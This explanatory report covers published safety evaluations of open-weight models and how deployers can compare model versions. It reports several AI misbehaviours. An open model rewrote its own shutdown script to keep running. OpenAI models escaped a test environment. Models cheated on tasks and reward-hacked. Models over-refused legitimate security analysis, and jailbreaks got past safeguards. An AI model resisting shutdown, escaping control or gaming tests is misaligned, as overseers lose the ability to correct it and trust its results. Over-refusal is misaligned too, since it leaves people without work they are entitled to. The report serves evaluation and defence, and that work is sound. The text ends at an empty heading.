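# Published safety comparisons of open-weight models: how deployers read them and developers release on them

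## Why deployers of open-weight models depend on published comparisons

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models. An open-source release would also include the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch, but most "open" AI releases leave those out. Closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their makers' servers, and customers send in requests and get answers back.

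Open-weight models are now used for a large share of everyday AI work. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Deployers, the organisations that run open-weight models in products or internal systems, have to judge whether each new version is safer than the one they already run. They mostly rely on safety comparisons, which are published results that compare models' safety behaviour or dangerous capabilities.

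### From developer to end user

The developer trains the model and uploads the weights, usually to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Other people then modify or host the model. A fine-tuner trains it further on their own data, say for legal work or a local language. Someone else quantises it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A host runs a copy and sells access over the internet. The deployer may take the model from any point in this chain, and the end user sees only the finished product.

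An open-weight model can go through several rounds of modification after its release. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, maps 146 derivatives of a single IBM base model. So one model name can refer to many checkpoints (exact sets of weights).

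Most of the protection around a closed model is outside the weights. Its maker can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Downloaded weights include only the safeguards trained into them, such as refusals and other cautious habits, and not the filters and monitors, or guardrails. Some developers publish a filter as a separate download, but the deployer has to install and run it, and anyone with the weights can leave it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for product builders.

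Deployers who pay a host may still have to do this work themselves. NVIDIA offers access to a DeepSeek model, but its page for it, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), notes that another company developed the model and makes users responsible for adding guardrails before deployment. The page also tells users to run additional tests with data from their own use case.

Faults found after release are harder still to fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can slow the spread of a model by taking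 down its download page, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes how repackaged copies remain in other accounts, file formats and registries.

A fix for an open-weight model therefore comes as another checkpoint, which the deployer has to find, evaluate and install. The upside is that a copy on the deployer's own server changes only when the deployer changes it, whereas GPT-4o's users got the bad update without asking for it.

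### What deployers gain

Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, gives lower cost, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models, but says many are not addressing the accompanying risks. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for example, does not have to send patient records to an outside company. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a local model answers without network delay and keeps working through a cloud outage, and that a healthy supply of open models stops a handful of firms from controlling the technology.

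Brookings also gives an example of how local control can help. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed Claude models, which refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face got further with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model trained by Z.ai in Beijing and quantised by Nvidia.

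The case for outside scrutiny is also strong, though Brookings overstates it by writing that only company insiders examine the inner workings of closed models and that open ones are easier to evaluate. Outsiders regularly test closed models through the makers' services. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways of wording requests to get past a model's refusals) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Access to the weights also lets outsiders look inside a model and see how it behaves after someone has altered it. Casper and colleagues, who list the dangers of open weights at length, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

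### Why they rarely do all the testing themselves

A deployer with the weights in hand could, in principle, ignore everyone else's results and run its own tests. Few can keep that up.

Developers release new checkpoints quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, both use the same 700-billion-parameter base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains come from further training. NVIDIA's page lists four checkpoints of DeepSeek V4. A deployer that spends three months testing one version may finish after its successor is out.

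The models are also very large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.65 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would take up about 1.65 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Testing also has to be repeated. As *EarlyEval* (2026) points out, a team building an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) tests again after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model, and does the same for every baseline. Comparing a successor with its predecessor takes at least two full passes.

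*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks has held steady or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance has dropped sharply. Running SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, costs thousands of dollars for some models, and such costs have shifted testing from universities towards private firms with capital. These figures are for capability benchmarks. Safety tests that put an agent through long tasks probably cost about as much, but a refusal test of a few hundred single questions should be far cheaper, so expense is a weak reason to skip it.

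In some places, the skills to test a model are scarcer than the money. Somebody has to write the tasks, decide what counts as a failure and check the grading. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili for a joint international exercise in 2025. A firm that wants a customer-service assistant for Nairobi is unlikely to have people with those skills on staff.

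Deployers cannot run some safety tests themselves, whatever their budget, because the evaluator keeps the tests private. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a private set of sensitive biology questions and a private test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent. The secrecy is sensible, since a public list of hazardous questions would itself be hazardous and developers could train on it. But a deployer that has fine-tuned GLM-5.2 cannot rerun the biology test on its own copy and can only read CAISI's results for the original model.

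Deployers cannot rely on developers' own documents for safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. It found that 498 had a model card, the document that gives a model's uses, limits and test results, and 376 had fields about safety. Many of those fields contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no details of how it had been tested or when it had failed. A model's popularity did not predict how detailed its documentation was. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, for example, yet Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

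### What the tests measure

"Safety" in these documents covers at least three different measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A capability test measures what harmful things a model can do. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

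A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), for example, tests whether the model rewrites a shutdown script to keep itself running. The simplest propensity measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, or how often the model declines harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Propensity tests have a particular weakness called evaluation awareness, in which a model that detects a test may behave better, or just differently, than it would in deployment.

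A robustness test measures whether safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them, as when a caller poses as the branch manager to try to talk a clerk into making a transfer. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output, which means little unless they also report the attack they used and what they counted as success. CAISI tested propensity by putting malicious cyber questions to each model plainly, then tested robustness by repeating the questions with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

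### Four kinds of comparison

Each kind of comparison suits a different decision.

Deployers compare a new version of a model with its predecessor to decide whether to upgrade. They mainly look for a safety regression, a safety measure on which the newer version does worse. Many published tables cannot show one. For example, NVIDIA's page compares four DeepSeek V4 checkpoints on ten benchmarks of coding, cybersecurity, reasoning and tool use. The results show that the newer versions are more capable, but none of the benchmarks measures refusals or propensities.

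Deployers turn to comparisons between rival models when choosing which one to adopt. CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 32% on ExploitBench, beating GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Rival models in a comparison may not have run under the same conditions. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the closed models' guardrails on, as the public gets them, and ran the open-weight models with none, as a self-hosting deployer would get them. This is fair to a buyer who wants to know how each model behaves as supplied, but it is a poor guide to which developer trained its model more carefully, because part of the gap comes from filters that GLM-5.2 did not have. The results also don't show how GLM-5.2 would perform behind a good filter.

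A deployer deciding how much to spend on guardrails can learn the most from a comparison of the same model with and without them. The difference is roughly how much safety the deployer loses by running the weights without guardrails, and how much it could regain by building its own, provided they work as well as the tester's. Concordia AI's report is unusual in including this comparison along with comparisons to the model's predecessor and to rival models.

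The last comparison is between a model before and after modification, for anyone who has fine-tuned or quantised a model or taken a copy from someone who has. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. Published results seldom help here, since a deployer's own variant does not exist until the deployer makes it. CAISI ran a small check of this kind, confirming that the quantised copy of GLM-5.2 it used matched Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This is decent evidence that quantising had not reduced the model's ability, but neither test would have detected a change in what it refuses.

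A deployer can draw on all four in what it tells customers and regulators. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to document risks and share that documentation with downstream users. A deployer that does no testing of its own has little to report beyond what it received.

### The deployer's own risk and misuse by strangers

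Suppose a firm runs GLM-5.2 as an assistant that reads staff email, and worries that the assistant will follow instructions hidden in a message from outside. CAISI's hijacking test covers this risk. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to hold out longer against tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed US models.

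CAISI reports separately on safeguards against misuse, where GLM-5.2 looks worse. It refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Little of this affects the email assistant. It concerns strangers who download the weights, which they can do whether the firm upgrades, keeps its current model or drops the project.

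Refusal scores are a limited guide to how people could misuse an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights can strip out the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing refusals has lately become much easier and more popular. Capability results therefore matter most for assessing misuse of the weights. Developers also use them to decide whether to release a model, based on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models.

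Readers can disagree about whether the same result is a merit or a fault. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, a host's own marketing, advertises that the model refused none of 840 security tasks. That is an advantage for a company hunting flaws in its own code, as Hugging Face discovered during its break-in. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks it set, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos saw this as a reason for concern, according to The Next Web.

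The two risks overlap when the deployer opens its product to the public. Customers may try to misuse the model, so weak refusals become the deployer's problem too. In that case, though, the deployer controls access and can put a filter in front of the model.

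## Collecting the published evidence and judging its source

Evidence about a new version tends to start with the developer's model card, which comes with the weights. Reports from government and outside evaluators usually follow within weeks, then safety indices add the model to their tables, and academic studies come last. A deployer can read the sources in the same order. For each one, it helps to ask who paid for the tests and who gave the testers access, because the answers often explain what the results leave out.

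### The developer's model card

A model card usually describes the exact checkpoint on the download page, while later sources often don't. But it also has the most obvious conflict of interest, since the developer pays for the tests, runs them and chooses which results to publish.

Developers differ widely in how much safety evidence they publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is among the more detailed documents. It lists the models' scores for refusals and jailbreak resistance next to those of OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to see whether the model could reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber danger. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model could not. When OpenAI ran biology tests on other developers' open models, at least one of them, unmodified,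 scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on most of the tests. OpenAI also states in the card that some deployers will need to add safeguards to match the protection on its own service.

In its model card for Gemma 3 (2025), Google instead claimed major improvements over earlier Gemma models in child safety, content safety and representational harms, but gave no figures. A deployer already running Gemma 2 can't tell whether violations fell from, say, 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Google also said it had tested only in English, which matters to anyone deploying in another language.

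The Hugging Face cards for Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) had benchmark scores and instructions for use, but no safety results. Moonshot's card for Kimi K2 (2025) was much the same, but the model's technical report listed its red-teaming pass rates beside those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. A reader who checks only the card could therefore miss safety results that the developer published in the technical report.

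Safety reporting can also change between models in the same family. Z.ai reported no safety results for GLM-5.2. Two months later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This is progress, but the scores measure what the model can do to a target, so a deployer can't use them to judge what it refuses.

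There is no good count of how many developers publish safety results. The survey by Chae and colleagues comes closest, but its figure of 376 in 500 includes model cards with only a general warning, so the share with actual results must be below three-quarters and is probably much lower.

Even when a model card reports many results, they need checking against someone else's tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The gap was narrower on the public SWE-bench Verified, at 75.3% against 87.1%. Tuning a model to public benchmarks could produce this pattern, but PortBench may just be harder.

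Safety scores have the same weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify. She adds that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the model to game them.

### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the technical requirements for integration and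 some information about the training data, but not refusal rates, jailbreak results or a comparison with the previous version.

The open-source exemption applies to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and usage. They do not have to provide documentation to downstream firms or keep technical documentation for regulators. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A licence that forbids commercial use would not qualify.

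The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Their developers must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They keep the evaluation results on file for the EU's AI Office, but the Act gives deployers no right to see them. In practice, a firm that builds on a very large model can demand the Annex XII list under Article 53 but not a safety score, and a firm that builds on a small model with an Apache licence can demand neither.

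### Government evaluators

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are publicly funded and do not sell models. They focus on national security risks, mostly cyber and biological, and on whether safeguards work.

Open weights make these evaluators unusually independent. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access, set conditions or distinguish test traffic from ordinary use. CAISI's capability tests of the closed models in the same report used versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation.

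CAISI seems to have tested GLM-5.2 fairly, though a reader may still wonder whether a US agency would be impartial towards a Chinese rival of American firms, especially as CAISI sorts its charts by country. Some of the report's results are favorable to the model. For example, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and it answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI also ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and at the precision Z.ai seems to use for its own customers, which an agency trying to make the model look bad probably wouldn't have done.

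The bigger problems for a deployer are the report's narrow scope and small test size. CAISI's cyber-safeguard test has only 30 requests, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. The report doesn't measure over-refusal, self-harm or bias, and its table of capability scores includes no earlier GLM model. A firm can use it to help choose between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, but will find little in it to help decide whether to upgrade from an earlier GLM.

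The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. The resulting gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months the institute had measured for earlier open-weight models.

### Outside evaluators

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached much the same conclusion using different tests. It placed the model's cyber capability in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 did well on bounded tasks but solved nothing on two suites of longer ones. CAISI, the UK institute and Irregular each wrote or chose their own tests, and all three found Opus 4.6 to be the nearest match. A deployer can therefore be fairly confident of that level, and more confident of it than of any single score.

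Findings about refusals are less consistent. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and The Next Web, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. This reflects well on Opus 4.7's safeguards but leaves its capability on that test unmeasured.

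SaferAI's "refused none" seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that the tasks were worded differently. CAISI gave each of its 30 requests a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. The ten exploit-building tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, stated no such purpose. SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks were probably more like these ten, and it described its biology tasks as dual-use. If so, the model's refusals depend much more on stated intent than on how dangerous the work is, and a deployer who read only one of the two reports would misjudge the model.

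Competitors publish evaluations as well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Z.ai's newer model for Anthropic. They report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if buyers distrust open ones, and its Claude models had guardrails that GLM-5.3's weights do not include. I would not throw the result out on those grounds, but

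 the capability findings are easier to rely on, because CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

Vendors of security tools have a subtler interest. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* covers two of their tests. Semgrep's test involved finding a common kind of access-control flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two Claude Code set-ups at 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, and Graphistry's own software running Claude Opus solved 35. Each vendor's product came out ahead in its own test, partly because the vendor had built workflows around the model for that sort of task. The scores for the bare models are still useful, since neither vendor had an obvious reason to favour GLM-5.2.

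The cloud company Ubicloud compared DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8. In some tests, the open-weight models' visible answers were fine, but their thinking traces (the working a model writes before it answers) contained secret or disallowed content. Standard benchmarks grade only the visible answer, so they counted these cases as passes. A deployer that shows users the trace, or stores it where staff can read it, should check which part of the output a tester graded.

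Few outside evaluators test a new model alongside its predecessor, but Concordia AI and Fangcun AI have published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro that allow this comparison.

### Safety indices

An index ranks many models by their results on the same tests. It saves a deployer a lot of work if it covers the harms and models relevant to the deployment.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index aimed directly at people choosing models. The company, which is better known for ranking models on capability and price, launched it on 1 December 2026. It combines five evaluations:

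- FORTRESS-AA builds on a benchmark from Scale Labs that tests safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, and checks for over-refusal too.
- CyberSecEval-AA covers help with cyberattacks.
- Iris Safety-AA adapts another public safety evaluation.
- OR-Bench-AA builds on a public benchmark of over-refusal.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

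The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns: offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It plans to add malicious tool calls, deception and sycophancy later. The index therefore has almost nothing on hijacking, which is the main worry of the firm with the email assistant.

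Each model's score is a weighted mean of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies the weighting by the severity of the harms. A deployer whose customers mostly ask harmless questions may care more about over-refusal, and should read the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, and closed models through their makers' own services with whatever filters those include. It did this to simulate how a motivated bad actor could use each model. The method is reasonable for that purpose, and CAISI used it too in its safeguard tests, but neither set of results shows how an open-weight model would perform with a filter added by the deployer. The separate chart for open-weight models is the better one to use, because every model in it ran without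 safety classifiers.

Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and about two dozen other organisations supported it. These partners helped identify the harms of most concern, and several of them, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, publish open-weight models. They have little room to bias the index while it covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, but that could change when it expands into areas that require more judgment.

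Gray Swan, another of the partners, runs its own tracker. On 2 December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a new tracker had found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The article's summary doesn't name the tracker, but the article is tagged with the name of Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, so the primary source is very probably Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

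The tracker has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, whose items Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. It covers agents' behaviour in more depth than Artificial Analysis does. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan also collects attacks through public contests. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, contestants attacked 24 models. Their attempts succeeded most often against an open-weight model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%), and least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

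Describing Gray Swan's tracker as independent needs some qualification. Gray Swan is a security company, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading AI companies. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models do well in the tracker. The tracker's changelog also lists a result for a Nemotron model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of Gray Swan's line of hardened models. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a way to report errors. But the test items are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the benchmarks to check the scores.

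A day after Whitehead's article, another company, Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project, released a ranking of agent safety that covers only open-weight models. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Another set of models graded the results. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied least often (3.6%), followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%), and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often (44.2%).

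When Arena counted the requests that a model carried out at least once in five tries, the average rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash reached 68.3%. More tries would raise the figure even if the model's behaviour never changed, although the news report presents the rise as defences loosening under repeated asking. If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each try, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the model refuses some requests fairly reliably and complies with others most of the time. A deployer would want to know which requests are which. Compliance averaged 18.9% on fraud and 11.6% on cyberattacks, so a bank and a software firm might draw different conclusions from the same ranking.

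Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model took an action before refusing. A test that graded only the final message would count those cases as refusals.

Other indices are less useful for an upgrade decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an independent review panel to grade companies, so two versions from one developer share a grade. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably, but its first four models were all closed. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* does grade an open-weight model, GLM-5, and gives it 63 out of 100. The four scores behind that figure are 96 for resistance to sociopolitical harms, 82 for anti-authoritarian alignment, 73 for human rights and 0 for resistance to historical revisionism. A publisher of school history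 books would need the separate scores, because the overall figure doesn't show the zero.

### Academic and advocacy studies

Academic studies take longer to come out, so the newest checkpoint in one may be two versions old when a deployer reads it. Their great advantage is that researchers often release their data.

XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and mixes in unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page gives the results of 81 models on all 450 prompts, or 36,450 responses. If a deployer's current model and its successor are both among the 81, the deployer can find the individual prompts on which they differ, which a summary score would not show. However, the lab marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well, and the models ran without a system prompt, which nearly every real product has.

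Academics also test conditions that commercial indices skip. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), which also covers the open-weight Qwen3-VL, found that safety results depended on the language, the evaluation scheme and whether the input was text or images. A good score on English text is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe in a product that processes photographs of Polish documents.

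Advocacy groups test for harms that match their mission, which can be useful when an index leaves those harms out. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested gpt-oss, Gemma-3, Phi-4 and Llama 3 on antisemitic content and on information that could help someone attack Jewish institutions. Artificial Analysis does not score bias, so a deployer running a public forum would have to consult studies like this one.

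### A form for each comparison

Seven entries are enough to make most comparisons usable later. The right-hand column fills them in for CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

| Entry | What to write down | Example: CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact name, precision and download source | GLM-5.2, FP8 version, from Hugging Face |
| Date | Date of the tests or the report, and of the model's release | Report 8 July 2026, release 16 June 2026 |
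| Access | Downloaded weights, developer's service or another host | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Guardrails | What was switched on, for each model | None added to open-weight models; on for closed models in safeguard tests, off in capability tests |
| Comparators | Other models tested, and whether the predecessor is one | Closed US models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6; no earlier GLM in the capability table |
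| Funder | Who paid, and what they sell or want | US government |
| Raw data | Single answers, summary scores or neither | Summary scores with error margins; safeguard questions private |

If an entry is still blank after a search, the deployer can ask the tester for the missing information. Blanks under "checkpoint" or "guardrails" are the most serious, because without those entries nobody can tell exactly what was tested. The funder entry also helps the deployer spot overlapping sources. For instance, Gray Swan and Scale both support the risk list behind Artificial Analysis's index, so agreement between that index and Gray Swan's tracker is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources.

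Publishers revise their pages, so it helps to save a copy of each source along with the form. CAISI's report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after 8 July.

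## Reading a comparison between two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI published its 84-page assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 25 November 2026. Many people will know it by one number, the 40% that Faisal (2026) put in the headline of *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. That is how often the model disabled its shutdown script when it ran without guardrails. The number is accurate, but it is little help to a firm deciding whether to upgrade from the previous version, V4 Pro 0424. The firm would need 0424's rate on the same test, which neither the headline nor Concordia AI's summary gives.

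### How Concordia AI ran the assessment

DeepSeek released 0813 on 13 August. NVIDIA describes it as the official release of V4 Pro, replacing a preview, presumably the April version. If so, some of the improvement between the two may just come from DeepSeek finishing a model it had released early. Concordia AI also tested two other open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

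Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 capability tests, 13 propensity tests and 7 robustness tests. They cover cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model acting outside its operators' control, for example by copying itself or preventing its own shutdown). With only seven robustness tests for five areas, the findings on attacks probably rest on one or two tests per area, though each test may contain many prompts.

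Concordia AI had black-box access, meaning it sent requests through an API and read the answers without looking inside the model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on processors it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. A tester who uses an API has to trust whoever runs it to serve the right model with the stated guardrails, so Concordia AI's results without guardrails are a stand-in for results from the raw weights. They are probably a good one, but a firm that hosts the weights at lower precision or with other settings could get different results.

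DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, regardless of the results, and designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. *DeepSeek pays for outside test* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also agreed not to review, change or block the findings. These terms rule out the most direct ways of softening a report, but Concordia AI also offers consulting and might soften its findings in the hope of more commissions. Still, the findings on shutdown and jailbreaks are unflattering, and an evaluator that took no money from DeepSeek found similar behaviour in a related model.

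Concordia AI also checked the evaluation logs for problems that would distort the scores. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that refuses a chemistry question can score the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Cheating can make it look more capable. V4 Pro 0813 showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, although Concordia AI found few outright shortcuts. This tendency matters to deployers beyond its effect on scores, because an agent that works around the rules of a test may also work around a company's procedures.

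### What changed between April and August

Concordia AI reached two overall conclusions, each based on a different comparison. It found that safety had improved substantially since 0424, and that 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas.

The firm can't tell from the second conclusion whether 0813 is more capable of harm than 0424. It may well be, since the newer V4 checkpoints score higher on coding and cybersecurity in NVIDIA's benchmark table. The firm could be upgrading to a model that behaves better but can do more damage when it misbehaves.

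Concordia AI's summary compares the two versions most directly on harmful manipulation. The new version is worse at covert manipulation because its attempts are easier to spot. It also avoids persuading people on harmful topics much more often than 0424 did, but still clearly less often than the rival models. On this measure, a firm upgrading from 0424 gets a safer model, but a firm choosing between V4 Pro and Kimi K3 for a public chatbot has a reason to prefer Kimi K3.

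In cyber offence, the model can help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, which makes break-ins easier for less skilled people. It can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique adds that it struggles most with attacks that need many steps over a long period. Irregular had found much the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

The biology results are harder to interpret. The model beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. How worrying this is depends partly on whose scores set the baselines, since beating students means much less than beating specialists. The results do not show that the model could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon. The model knows a great deal about chemistry, but it did not score highest among the tested models on difficult reasoning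 or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

The shutdown result falls under loss of control. According to Faisal, Concordia AI gave the model a task in an environment that also held a script for shutting the model down at the end. Without guardrails, the model rewrote this script in 40% of relevant cases. In one run it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With guardrails, the rate fell to 12%. The researchers caution against reading this as intent, and they found that the model had only limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods.

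"Improved substantially" summarizes results across many tests, so safety could still have worsened on one of them. The firm should find the tests in the full report that are closest to its own product and compare the two versions on those, using the same guardrail settings for both.

### Jailbreaks and guardrails

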